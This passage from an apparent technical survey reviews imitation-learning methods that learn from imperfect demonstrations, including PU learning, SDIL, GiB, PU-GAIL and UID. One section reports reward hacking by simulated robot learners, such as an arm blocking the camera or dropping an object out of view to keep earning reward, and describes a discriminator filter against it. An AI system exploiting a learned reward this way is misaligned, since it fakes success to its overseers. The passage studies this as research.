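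A small example shows how the negative values arise. Suppose a discriminator gives 0.99 to every good pair and 0.01 to every bad one, and the scores r are all 0 or 1. At β = 0, the loss uses only scored pairs and equals 0.01. If 35% of the scored pairs and 33% of the unscored ones are good, a difference that can easily arise by chance, the loss at β = 0.8 drops to about −0.06 with the same discriminator.

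This example also casts doubt on the choice of β. Wu and colleagues derive the β that minimises sampling variance, assuming that the variance's covariance term is small. But when the discriminator is accurate and the scores are clear-cut, the covariance is large and negative, and the best β is close to zero. Their error bound also suggests that unscored data has only a modest benefit. Its sampling term is proportional to (3−β)/√n + β/√m, where n and m are the numbers of scored and unscored pairs. With 500 scored and 2,000 unscored pairs, this term is only 13% smaller at β = 0.8 than at β = 0. The unscored pairs probably help more in the next stage, by giving the learner more behaviour to imitate.

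### Two ways to use the scores

Wu and colleagues use the scores in two adversarial imitation methods. The first, 2IWIL, trains the discriminator, predicts a score for each unscored pair, and weights all pairs by their scores divided by the mean score. Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the imitation.

The second method, IC-GAIL, mixes the learner's behaviour with the non-optimal part of the data and trains the learner until the mixture matches the whole dataset, without predicting scores. It represents the non-optimal part by weighting each scored pair by 1−r. When the learner's share of the mixture equals the share of the data that is optimal, the mixture can match the dataset only if the learner behaves optimally.

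In the experiments, a third of the pairs were optimal, but Wu and colleagues set the learner's share to 0.7 because learning is slow when this share is low. With that setting, a perfect match would require a learner whose behaviour is only 48% optimal. They acknowledge the bias but still report near-optimal policies in four of five tasks. The formula doesn't explain that success, so it may depend on how training proceeds before it reaches a perfect match.

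The five tasks used simulated robots. An optimal policy and two partly trained ones each supplied a third of the pairs, and a random 20% of them received scores. Both methods clearly beat adversarial imitation that ignored the scores, and also beat versions that used only the scored pairs, with or without weights. The gain was smaller on Walker2d, where Wu and colleagues suspect the scores carried too little information. On the ant task, performance rose as they added more unscored data.

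The scores in these experiments came from a classifier trained beforehand on the demonstrations, not from people. Another classifier can probably learn to predict such scores more easily than human judgements. To imitate less accurate scorers, Wu and colleagues added random noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 to the ant's scores. Both methods remained robust, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the methods can cope with human error.

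This is a mild test because the loss is linear in r, so independent errors that average zero don't change the expected loss of any given discriminator. People are also likely to share errors, such as underrating an unfamiliar style. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) note that even people can find it hard to recognise unreliable strategies in robot demonstrations. If every scorer rates passing an obstacle on the right 0.3 too low, adding more scorers won't correct the error.

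Scores for single steps are also hard to obtain. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) compared its method with 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on data without confidence scores. It scored each step by the normalised reward of the demonstrator who took it, so a demonstrator's good and bad steps got the same score.

### Scoring skills

Zhao and colleagues' method, SDIL, needs a clean set instead of human scores. It sorts actions into groups called *skills*, which are ways of acting in some part of the state space, such as heading for the gap in a particular wall. It then scores each skill by how much clean demonstrators favour it and passes the scores to individual actions.

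The first phase learns the skills from all the demonstrations, clean and noisy:

1. An encoder network turns the last five state-action pairs, the current state and the next state into a vector.
2. The method compares this vector with K learned skill vectors. The probability of choosing a skill is proportional to 1 divided by its distance, so distances of 1, 2 and 4 give probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.
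3. A second network predicts the action from the state and the chosen skill.

Accurate prediction alone doesn't make the skills differ, so each one could become an average of everybody's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a term based on *mutual information*, which measures how much a step reveals about its skill. The term encourages similar steps to use the same skill and dissimilar steps to use different ones. At first, two steps count as similar if a clustering algorithm puts their states in the same group. Training gradually switches to using distances between the encoder's vectors, as these become more reliable.

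Each skill k then gets two numbers. Its *preference score* compares how often the clean and the noisy demonstrations use it:

$$\text{pref}_k = \frac{p_k^{\text{clean}}-p_k^{\text{noisy}}}{p_k^{\text{clean}}+\delta},$$

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Its *accuracy* is the average probability that the second network gives to the demonstrated action when the skill is in use. SDIL multiplies the two numbers and normalises the products to between −1 and 1, which gives the skill scores q_k. The score of an unlabelled action is the average over the skills it might belong to:

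$$\text{score}(s,a)=\sum_{k} p(k)\,q_k.$$

Every action in the clean set simply gets a score of 1.

When δ is negligible, the preference score is 1 − 1/r_k, where the density ratio r_k is the skill's frequency in the clean data divided by its frequency in the noisy data. Preference therefore ranks skills in the same order as the density ratio, so it also measures resemblance to the clean set. The advantage of scoring skills is that thousands of steps can share one, while an exact state-action pair may occur only once. With few skills, there are few ratios to estimate, and memorising single pairs is harder.

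Grouping could also help with behaviour that no clean run contains. If one skill covered leaving any room by its nearest gap, clean runs through other rooms would give it a high score, and the actions for leaving the side room would get the same score. However, Zhao and colleagues' plots of the skills learned in their four-room maze show that each skill belonged to a particular region. A skill used only in the side room would have a clean frequency of zero and so a very low score.

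Zhao and colleagues describe this as PU learning, but it uses neither η nor the corrected loss, so a negative preference doesn't mean that a skill is mostly bad. Under the labelled-at-random assumption, preference is zero when the proportion of good actions among the skill's unlabelled actions is the same as in U. If 80% of U is good, a skill whose actions are good 70% of the time has a preference of −0.14.

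### An example with three skills

Suppose SDIL has learned three skills, and δ is close to zero. The last two columns show two ordinary ways to normalise the products. Min-max scaling maps the lowest product to −1 and the highest to 1. The other method divides each product by the largest magnitude among them.

| Skill | Clean use | Noisy use | Preference | Accuracy | Product | Min-max | Divided by largest |
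|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.14 | 0.8 | −0.11 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | −7.00 | 0.7 | −4.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Noisy demonstrators use skill B slightly more than clean ones do. Min-max scaling gives skill B a score of 0.74, close to the best skill's score, while division gives it −0.02. An action that belongs to A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 scores 0.70 with min-max scaling and −0.05 with division. Zhao and colleagues say only that they normalise the products "into the range [-1, 1]", which fits both methods.

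In both methods, one rare skill can determine the scale, because preference can't exceed 1 but has almost no lower limit. Suppose the clean set consists of ten runs of 23 steps. Skill C's clean use of 0.05 then comes from about 12 steps, most of which could be from one run. If its clean use were 0.025 instead, its product would be −10.5, and min-max scaling would raise B from 0.74 to 0.87 even if nothing about B had changed.

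Normalising also makes the scores relative. Even if all of U were as good as C, min-max scaling would still give one skill a score of −1 because of chance differences in how often the skills were used. Dividing by p_clean + p_noisy in the preference formula would avoid much of this problem. The preference would then always lie between −1 and 1, and the products would be 0.45, −0.05 and −0.54 without any scaling.

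### Accuracy measures predictability

Zhao and colleagues expect good skills to have high accuracy, but accuracy measures only how predictable the actions are. If every walker makes the same wrong turn, the network can predict that turn almost perfectly. If clean walkers pass an obstacle on the left and right equally often, and one skill covers both choices, that skill's accuracy is only about 0.5, although both choices are good.

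Multiplying by accuracy has the opposite effect on skills that clean demonstrators avoid, because their preferences are negative. With a preference of −7, a consistent mistake with 0.9 accuracy scores −6.3, while random fumbling with 0.1 accuracy scores −0.7. Fumbling therefore scores better than the consistent mistake, even though random actions are a common kind of poor demonstration. Accuracy might measure how clearly a skill is defined, but it isn't evidence of quality.

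The encoder also uses the next state, because otherwise it would have no information about the current action, and all actions taken in the same state after the same history would get the same score. The next state shows what the demonstrator did, such as where the walker went in the maze or which medication was just given in the hospital records. The drawback is that accuracy becomes easier to achieve, because a skill can simply encode the action that the second network has to predict.

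### Updates, the threshold and low-scored actions

The scores also affect how SDIL learns the skills. When SDIL pairs a step with a similar one, it excludes candidates whose scores differ too much, and the resulting pairs shape the skills. The new skills then produce new scores, which creates the same kind of feedback as repeated relabelling. To reduce instability, Zhao and colleagues recompute the skill scores only every N_PU passes through the data. The skills can adjust to fixed scores between updates, but a wrong score can still affect the skills used to compute the next scores. Their ablation tests don't vary the interval.

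Zhao and colleagues first describe the threshold ε as a limit on how different two scores may be, so a larger value should keep more pairs. But when they report their experiments, they say that a larger ε makes the method trust fewer steps. They recommend about 0.1 for the four-room maze and find fairly stable performance between 0.1 and 0.5 on the hospital data, but readers would need to know which definition they used to apply this advice.

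If ε limits the difference, the scaling matters again. In the example, division gives even the best skill a score of only 0.12, while clean actions score 1. The largest ε that Zhao and colleagues tested was 0.5, so no unlabelled action that belongs entirely to one skill could pair with a clean one. Min-max scaling would let actions from skill A pair with clean ones. This makes min-max scaling, or something similar, seem more likely, though not certain.

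The second phase turns the skills into a policy. A new encoder, which doesn't see the next state, learns from the clean set which skill to choose, while the skills stay fixed. SDIL then trains all the parts together to imitate the clean set and to avoid unlabelled actions whose scores fall below a fixed threshold. For those actions, it minimises log π(a|s), which makes them less likely. (Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *PN-GAIL*, also try to use the non-optimal information in imperfect demonstrations.)

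This last step makes scoring errors more harmful. Cloning would ignore an action with a weight of zero, whereas SDIL trains the policy against it. In the example, a threshold of zero would count actions from skill B as bad if the scores came from division. Those actions make up 40% of the noisy data, and clean demonstrators use the same skill for 35% of their steps. The term also has no lower limit. It is −4.6 when the policy gives an action a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, so training can keep lowering the probability of actions the policy already almost never takes.

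### Results in two mazes and a hospital

Zhao and colleagues tested SDIL in FourRoom, a maze of four connected rooms, and in DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. They also tested it on the sepsis records from MIMIC-IV, a public database. The table shows averages over five training runs. The hospital column shows the accuracy of predicting the next treatment, so the confounding between treatment and severity affects it.

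| Method | Training data | FourRoom reward | DoorKey reward | Hospital accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | clean | 27.6 | 83.4 | 43.7% |
| Plain cloning | all | 26.7 | 81.8 | 41.1% |
| SDIL | clean | 28.2 | 86.1 | 44.6% |
| DWBC | all | 28.3 | 87.1 | 45.1% |
| SDIL without the next state | all | 31.2 | 92.3 | 48.1% |
| SDIL | all | 33.5 | 93.2 | 49.4% |

SDIL gained little over plain cloning when both used only clean data, so most of its advantage came from the noisy demonstrations. Without the mutual-information term, SDIL learned little that was useful from the noisy demonstrations. The term's best weight was between about 0.8 and 1.5, and performance fell when the weight exceeded 2. The tests don't isolate the effect of the skill scores or compare the scores with the actual quality of the actions, so the gain might come mainly from learning distinct skills and then fine-tuning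 them on clean data.

Zhao and colleagues explain SDIL's lead over DWBC differently, saying that DWBC gives every step in a trajectory the same score. But in Xu and colleagues' original DWBC, the discriminator scores each state-action pair separately. So do the discriminators in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025), which adapts DWBC to include known bad demonstrations. DWBC is therefore more fine-grained than SDIL. Zhao and colleagues may have tested a different method that gives each trajectory one score. If they ran the original DWBC, their results suggest that pooling evidence across similar steps can work better than judging each pair alone.

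The datasets also don't match the problem SDIL is meant to solve, which is learning from a small clean set and a large noisy one. Each maze had 2,000 clean and 2,000 noisy runs, and the hospital data had almost twice as many clean records as noisy ones. Training used three tenths of the demonstrations, including 600 clean runs from each maze. Having that much clean data makes the use of each skill easy to estimate and avoids the imbalance that concerned Yoon and Seo.

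A further test cut the clean training set to as little as a tenth of its size, or about 60 runs in the mazes. Performance fell as the clean set shrank, but SDIL with half of the clean runs still beat cloning trained on the full clean set. This is good evidence that noisy demonstrations can replace some clean ones, but it doesn't show that the skill scores would work with ten clean runs and a thousand noisy ones.

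The noisy FourRoom runs were also unusual because they ended at a wrong position but averaged 21 steps, compared with 23 for the clean runs. They may contain many efficient steps through the rooms and go wrong mostly near the end, which would suit a method that looks for shared skills. Runs full of hesitation and random moves could be harder to sort.

### Sifting subtasks without a clean set

Good in Bad (GiB), the method of Sojib and colleagues, works with consecutive stretches of a run instead of skills. Instead of a clean set, it relies on a majority of good demonstrations. It has three stages:

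1. A network learns to predict actions and gives each run a weight close to 0 or 1. A run tends to get a low weight if its actions, its path or its final state differ from the majority's.
2. A script cuts each run into subtasks, such as picking up an object and placing it in a drawer. On the real robot, the script looks for events such as the gripper opening or the arm rising above a certain height.
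3. For each subtask, GiB computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the network's state features z in the good runs. It then averages each stretch's distance from this mean and drops the ρ stretches that are furthest away.

The distance, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

It measures deviation relative to how much good demonstrations vary. For example, a feature value 2 units from the mean is 4 standard deviations away if the standard deviation among good demonstrations is 0.5, but only half a standard deviation away if it is 4.

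GiB scores stretches from all runs, so it can keep the good part of a run that the first stage rejected and remove a mistake from a run that the first stage accepted. The table compares the success rates of GiB and BED, an earlier method that drops whole runs and that GiB uses as its first stage. The drawer task used a real robot, and the others were simulated.

| Task | All data | Known good runs | Whole-run filter (BED) | Subtask filter (GiB) |
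|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square peg | 34% | 45% | 45% | 49% |
| Mug | 73% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Coffee | 73% | 81% | 74% | 76% |
| Kitchen | 79% | 77% | 87% | 87% |
| Drawer | 15% | 15% | 45% | 70% |

In simulation, the subtask filter was never more than 4 points better than the whole-run filter. On the real robot, it succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, compared with 18 for the whole-run filter. That difference is unlikely to be purely due to chance in the trials, but the drawer results are hard to interpret because the whole-run filter, which can only keep or drop complete runs, did 30 points better than training on the known good runs. Either some of the flawed runs were useful as a whole, or results varied a lot between trained policies. If results did vary that much, some of GiB's lead might also be luck.

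Scoring segments doesn't guarantee an improvement. S2I, another method in the comparison, ranks segments using a fixed set of good demonstrations. It averaged 39% in the four simulated tasks, compared with 65% for training on all the data, and never succeeded on the real robot. Sojib and colleagues suspect inaccurate camera calibration in the real-robot test but don't explain the poor results in simulation.

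The number of stretches to drop also matters. On the square-peg task, the best choice was 40. Lay users contributed 30 runs with two subtasks each, or 60 stretches in total, so if the 40 all came from lay users, a third of their stretches were worth keeping. But Sojib and colleagues arrived at 40 by training policies and measuring their success, which a strictly offline learner can't do.

GiB's score, like SDIL's, measures resemblance, but to the majority. In one coffee-making run, the distance peaked when the robot nudged a fallen pod upright, a rare but useful recovery, and then declined over the next 200 steps. Averaging over the whole stretch hides that decline. Sojib and colleagues suggest using such declines to detect recoveries, but GiB doesn't do this yet.

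Different styles are less of a problem if each is common. In another kitchen task, 20 runs lifted a pot by its left handle, 20 lifted it by its right handle, and 20 contained errors. BED identified all 20 runs with errors and didn't reject either style as inconsistent. This result doesn't show how BED would treat a good style that appears in only two or three runs.

### Choosing what to score

The best unit to score depends on where quality changes. If each run comes from one consistent policy, as in PUBC's robot data, a whole-run score uses the most evidence and loses nothing. If people make isolated mistakes in a task with clear stages, subtasks are a natural choice. But GiB's script divides each run into a fixed number of subtasks, so a user who retries a failed step can shift all the later boundaries.

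Skills don't need such boundaries, and they can pool similar steps from many runs. But the method has to learn the groups at the same time as the policy, and a skill that mixes good and bad actions gives them similar scores. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* avoids explicit groups by comparing the learner's performance with the demonstrations, and it can learn from good snippets of a run. It requires practice in the environment, so it doesn't suit a learner with only fixed records.

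Single-step scores make sense when the state contains enough context and a smooth discriminator can share evidence between similar steps. A practitioner can check whether single-step scores are needed by computing them and comparing the average scores of blocks within each run. In the 100-step example, chance alone would give the ten block averages a variance of about 0.025, and the dead end adds 0.16. If the observed variance is no larger than expected by chance, the scores don't separate good stretches from bad ones, and using one score for the whole run loses little information. Neighbouring steps often share errors, though, so the practitioner should estimate the chance variance from clean runs rather than from a formula that assumes independence.

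## Scoring behaviour during online training

Most of the methods so far learn from fixed records. A learner that can practise safely, usually in a simulator, also produces its own behaviour, which a discriminator can score during training. Reinforcement learning then uses the score as a reward and changes the policy to increase it.

### How a score becomes a reward

The standard method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a loop. The learner acts in the environment and stores what happened. A discriminator then learns to give behaviour a score d, near 1 for the expert's and near 0 for the learner's. Finally, reinforcement learning updates the policy to increase its total reward, with each step earning −log(1−d).

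Let c be the frequency of a state in the clean data and p its frequency in the learner's practice data. The ideal score is c/(c+p), so the reward is log(1 + c/p). Suppose one corridor of the maze makes up 10% of the clean steps. Each step there earns a reward of 2.4 if the learner spends 1% of its time in the corridor, but only 0.29 if it spends 30%. The reward keeps shifting towards states the learner visits too rarely. When the two frequencies match everywhere, the ideal score is 0.5 at every step.

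Unlike cloning weights, rewards add up over a run. Since −log(1−d) is never negative, a learner can increase its total reward by prolonging the run. Ten steps to the exit at 0.69 each give a total of 6.9, but pacing for 100 steps at 0.1 each gives 10. Orsini and colleagues found that this reward did much better than the alternatives in tasks where good runs were also long. The advantage disappeared once they extended every finished run with a special end state. Mostly negative rewards instead encourage the learner to end a run early, which *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) suggests is why two reward functions did badly on a set of small video games.

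### When the learner gets good, the discriminator gets worse

Early in training, a discriminator can distinguish the learner from the expert by how well the task is going. Once the learner is competent, that difference disappears, but the two still have different labels. The discriminator can then lower its loss only by using other differences, such as the lighting.

Suppose the expert's maze recordings are slightly brighter than the learner's. Once the learner reaches the exit every time, brightness is the best remaining way to tell their recordings apart. A discriminator that relies on it scores all of the learner's steps near zero, so a perfect run earns no more reward than a run into a dead end.

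*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) found that GAIL discriminators exploit features irrelevant to the task, which lowers task performance. The problem is worse when expert data is scarce or the observations are camera images. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) explains that the policy can then settle in a part of the state space that corresponds to no meaningful behaviour.

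Researchers usually respond by restricting the discriminator. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue instead that the labels are wrong. If the expert's runs are examples of success, the discriminator should separate success from failure. As the learner improves, more of its attempts succeed, but nobody has marked which ones, so the attempts are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

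### The PU version of GAIL

Xu and Denil therefore train the discriminator with the non-negative PU loss, using the practice data P as the unlabelled set:

$$L(d)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\left[-\log d\right]+\max\left\{-\beta,\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[-\log(1-d)\right]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\left[-\log(1-d)\right]\right\}.$$

Here η is the share of the practice data that is successful, and β is the slack from Kiryo and colleagues' procedure. Xu and Denil appear to swap the two datasets inside the maximum when they write the loss out with logarithms. The version here follows their general formula, and Orsini and colleagues give the same version. The discriminator takes only states as input, and the reward is still −log(1−d).

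The method still assumes that all the demonstrations are good, and it doesn't use doubtful recordings, even as unlabelled data.

With unlimited data, the score is ηc/p, capped at 1. The table compares it with GAIL's score at η = 0.5.

| c/p | GAIL score | GAIL reward | PU score | PU reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.8 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
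| 2 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1 | unlimited |

Below the cap, both methods rank states in the same order, as in the offline case. The PU reward rises much more steeply, which isn't obviously an advantage. Orsini and colleagues tested another reward function with an exponential term, and it did far worse than the others until they clipped large values. So if PU learning helps, it is again probably because it discourages memorising the expert's images when data is finite.

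### Walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker and on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. The discriminators took camera images as input. All the demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, and each method had five training runs.

| Task | Demonstrations | η | GAIL | PU version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
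| Walking | 50 | 0.25 | near expert level | near expert level |
| Lifting | 50 | 0.5 | worse than the PU version | near expert level, and faster |
| Stacking | 200 | 0.7 | overfits from about 10 million steps | far better than GAIL, but below expert level |

This was a strong version of GAIL. Like the PU discriminator, its discriminator was trained on images with random crops, flips, colour changes and noise. Without this augmentation, GAIL's discriminator overfitted on the lifting task from the start and the policy didn't learn.

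Xu and Denil held out some expert runs and some failed runs to test the discriminators. On the lifting task, both GAIL's discriminator and the PU discriminator recognised the failures throughout training. GAIL's discriminator kept classifying its own training demonstrations as successes but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out expert runs, because it had learned to recognise particular recordings. The PU discriminator accepted all the training demonstrations and all the held-out expert runs.

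They then varied η on the same task. The discriminator classified everything as a failure when η was low and as a success when η was high. At η = 0.5, it classified both held-out sets correctly and the policy performed best.

In a harder test, the objects that the arm should ignore were 5 cm cubes in the demonstrations but 4 × 4 × 8 cm blocks during practice. Any discriminator could use this difference to separate the two datasets. The PU version still beat GAIL.

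That result is surprising at first, because the labelled-at-random assumption fails completely. No practice image shows the cubes, so c is zero for all of them and so is the ideal score. But the loss can't easily drive the scores to zero, because the reversed step in Kiryo and colleagues' procedure raises the practice scores when they fall too low. Xu and Denil describe the loss as a regulariser that makes the classifier treat some share of the unlabelled data as positive without specifying which examples. In this test, the network evidently selected them fairly well.

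A broader comparison by Orsini and colleagues was less favourable to the PU loss. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying dozens of design choices. On average, the PU loss did worse than spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. On the four easiest walking tasks, hardly any form of regularisation made a difference. But once each method had good settings, the PU loss beat spectral normalisation on the only two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail.

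Part of the average gap came from tuning. The PU loss worked much better when the discriminator's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The floor in the loss improved performance on the walking tasks but reduced it on the robot-hand tasks.

Two tasks are too few to support a general claim about human data. A plausible reason for the result is that the human demonstrators chose when to stop, whereas the learner's runs always lasted 200 steps, so even a skilled learner might not be able to reproduce the demonstrators' distribution of states. GAIL would then always penalise the learner for the difference. The PU loss still allows some of the learner's behaviour to count as good.

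### Where to trust a learned reward

Xu and Denil use the same loss to address *reward exploitation*, also known as reward hacking. This problem can arise when people have given rewards to some recorded states and a network has learned to predict rewards for all the others. The network's errors are largest far from the rated states, and reinforcement learning tends to find states whose rewards the network overestimates.

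It happened in all three tasks:

- The walker struck a walking pose and stood still.
- The arm dropped the banana, but kept earning a high reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view.
- In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of the objects.

To prevent this, Xu and Denil train a discriminator with the rated states as positives and the practice data as the unlabelled set. "Positive" no longer means good behaviour here. The rated states come from every stage of an earlier policy's training, including random exploration, and what they have in common is that the reward network fits them. The learner receives

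$$\hat r(s)=\begin{cases} r(s) & \text{if } d(s)>0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where r is the predicted reward, which must not be negative.

In the examples that Xu and Denil show, the filter cut the reward soon after each exploit began. With the filter, the learner did about as well on lifting as a policy trained on the true reward, and it reached optimal performance on stacking. Using the lowest reward predicted by an ensemble helped the walker only for a while, because eventually no member of the ensemble was reliable. With an ordinary discriminator, trained with all practice data labelled negative, the learner improved at first but then got worse on both arm tasks. Again, η = 0.5 worked best on lifting.

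The hard threshold can also remove reward from good states. At η = 0.5, an ideal score exceeds 0.5 only for states that are more common in the rated data than in the learner's own. If the banana is in the air in 10% of the rated states, and a skilled learner holds it up 60% of the time, those states score about 0.08 and lose their reward. The good results suggest that the network gave higher scores than the ideal discriminator would, so a better fit could have made the learner worse.

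### A fixed η when the success rate is rising

Xu and Denil point out that the true η should rise as the policy improves, but they keep their assumed value fixed. If that value is 0.5, the ideal score of a state is the true chance that it comes from a success, multiplied by 0.5/η and capped at 1.

| Stage | True η | State seen only in successes | State from a success 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
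| Early | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Early in training, the scores are too high. Every state with at least a one in ten chance of coming from a successful attempt gets the top score, so a promising start earns the same reward as a finished task.

The floor causes another problem at this stage. Suppose a discriminator gives 0.9 to successes and 0.01 to failures. At a true η of 0.05, the difference inside the maximum is about −1.03, so the procedure treats a good discriminator as an overfitted one. If successes still scored 0.9, failures would have to score 0.66 to bring the difference to zero.

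The lifting plots show no obvious damage of this kind, since the discriminator classified held-out failures correctly throughout. But if the plots count the states that score above 0.5, such damage could go unnoticed. Successes at 0.55 and failures at 0.32 would satisfy the floor and still be on the correct sides of the threshold.

Late in training, the error reverses and GAIL's original problem partly returns. If 90% of the practice data are successes but the loss assumes 50%, the loss treats half the data as failures, although four fifths of that half are successes. The discriminator can lower its loss by using an irrelevant feature to identify these successes. The incentive to do so is weaker than in GAIL, which treats every success by the learner as a failure. Once the learner matches the expert exactly, all ideal scores are 0.5 and the discriminator gives no guidance.

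Keeping old attempts in the practice data slows the drift in the share of successes. If the success rate rises steadily from 0% to 100% and the learner keeps every attempt, successes make up 50% of the data at the end, compared with 95% if it keeps only the last tenth of its attempts. The best η therefore depends on how much history the learner stores as well as on its skill. Orsini and colleagues found that a large store of past attempts worked best for training the discriminator, and that η = 0.7 suited most of their tasks.

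The η values Xu and Denil chose don't follow the final success rates either. They used the lowest, 0.25, for walking, where the learner nearly matched the expert, and the highest for stacking, where it didn't. They report that on the lifting task, the share of practice states classified as successes ended up close to the assumed η. This is weak evidence that the value was right, because the loss pulls the scores towards it. As long as no score reaches the cap, the average ideal score over the practice data equals the assumed η, whatever the true success rate.

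Xu and Denil suggest two remedies, a schedule that raises η over time and a running estimate of it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, tried schedules in a related setting, where a network generates pictures and a PU discriminator allows for some of them being realistic. They compared four rules on pictures of cats:

| Rule for η | Result |
|---|---|
| Smooth rise from 0.1 to 0.7 | better than the fast rise, and fairly stable later on |
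| Fast rise from 0.3 to 0.7 | worst average quality |
| Fixed at 0.3 | stable and competitive |
| Fixed at 0.5 | worst at first, best at the end, with large swings |

Raising η over time had no clear advantage, even though the pictures improved during training. None of the rules measured how many pictures were realistic, and the schedules may have had the wrong shape. A running estimate could come from checking a sample of recent attempts by hand, or from the estimators described earlier, which are weak when good and bad behaviour overlap.

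Another way to avoid the drift is to finish the PU step before online training begins. η then stays constant because the recorded mixture doesn't change. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) applies PU learning to a small expert set and a larger set of general demonstrations to learn skills, which then speed up reinforcement learning.

### UID: learning from a mixture with no clean set

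Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reverse the roles. Their method, UID, has no clean set. The demonstrations U are the unlabelled mixture, and the learner's own behaviour is the labelled class. They assume that a share α of the demonstrations resembles what the learner currently does, and train the discriminator to pick out the rest:

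$$L_{\text{UID}}(d)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[-\log(1-d)\right]+\max\left\{0,\;\mathbb{E}_{U}\left[-\log d\right]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[-\log d\right]\right\}.$$

This is the non-negative PU loss with the two classes swapped. If a pair has frequency u in the demonstrations, the pair's ideal score is 1 − αp/u, or zero if that is negative. A pair scores well if demonstrators produce it more often than the learner does.

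Instead of using a clean set, the method assumes that the learner starts out behaving like the bad demonstrators, so any demonstrated behaviour it doesn't yet produce is good. The score itself includes no measure of quality. The table shows how the ideal scores change with the learner's behaviour when 30% of the demonstrated behaviour is good and α is 0.7, alongside the scores of a GAIL discriminator trained on the same mixture.

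| Learner's behaviour | UID: good | UID: bad | GAIL: good | GAIL: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 20% good | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 30% good | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All good | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |

At first, UID steers the learner towards good behaviour more clearly than GAIL does. But this preference disappears once the learner is as good as the average demonstrator, and a learner that behaves perfectly earns its highest reward for making mistakes. Wang, Du and Xu prove a version of this, showing that the objective reaches its optimum when the learner imitates the entire mixture. They present the progression from good demonstrations to the others as a kind of curriculum. Somebody who wants only the good behaviour has reason to stop training early, but it is hard to know when without a clean set or a reward.

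Their measurements fit this account. The discriminator recognised the optimal demonstrations well at the start of training and less well later, while GAIL's discriminator accepted good and bad demonstrations alike.

Wang, Du and Xu mixed equal amounts of data from one optimal policy and three worse ones, which were either early versions of a trained policy or copies of the optimal one with added noise. They tested three simulated robots and added UID to two adversarial methods, GAIL and a variant called WAIL. Adding UID raised the average return in all 12 comparisons, by between 8% and 52%. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons with GAIL. Each method has the same optimum with or without UID, so the gap would disappear if training reached it. UID's advantage therefore probably comes from how training proceeds before then.

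In another test, five methods learned from ten human demonstrations of fitting a nut onto a peg, only three of which were good by the task's reward. UID ranked first after 3 million steps of online training. This is an encouraging result on real human mistakes, but it comes from a single task.

On the mixed robot data, the PU version of GAIL did no better than GAIL and sometimes did worse. There was no reason to expect it to help, because it treats every demonstration as good. It allows for a learner that is sometimes right, but only the other PU method allows for demonstrators who are sometimes wrong.

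The starting assumption needs more testing. Imperfect demonstrations from early versions of a trained policy are close to an ideal case for UID, because the learner is likely to go through similar stages. Human mistakes can be more purposeful. If half of the maze walkers head for the same dead end while the untrained learner jitters on the spot, UID rewards heading for the dead end as well as for the exit, because the learner doesn't yet do either.

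### Refining an offline scorer during practice

Online training can also improve a scorer that has already learned from recordings. Pretraining only the policy isn't enough. Orsini and colleagues pretrained the policy by behavioural cloning before adversarial training and found that this helped very little overall. The policy usually deteriorated quickly because the discriminator and the network that predicts future rewards still had random weights.

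Pan and colleagues instead begin practice with the scorer that they trained on differences between demonstrators. Their method, LEOS-IL, updates this scorer with three terms:

1. The original loss, which asks the scorer to explain who recorded each pair.
2. A penalty, −log(1−d), on every pair that the learner produces.
3. A smoothing term, which blends a presumed good pair with one of the learner's and trains the scorer to give the blend an intermediate score.

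The policy trains on the reward −log(1−d), and the scorer reselects the presumed good pairs after each round. The table shows average returns when only a tenth of the demonstrated pairs were good. Unlike LEOS-IL, the GAIL runs in the second column used information about which pairs were good.

| Robot | GAIL, all pairs | GAIL, good pairs only | LEOS-IL | Policy behind the good pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
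| Ant | 1,440 | 5,542 | 5,932 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,163 | 9,194 | 7,335 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 37 | 244 | 195 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 738 | 3,533 | 2,962 | 5,639 |

LEOS-IL came fairly close to GAIL with perfect labels and beat it on the ant. When half the pairs were good, it beat GAIL with perfect labels on three of the four robots.

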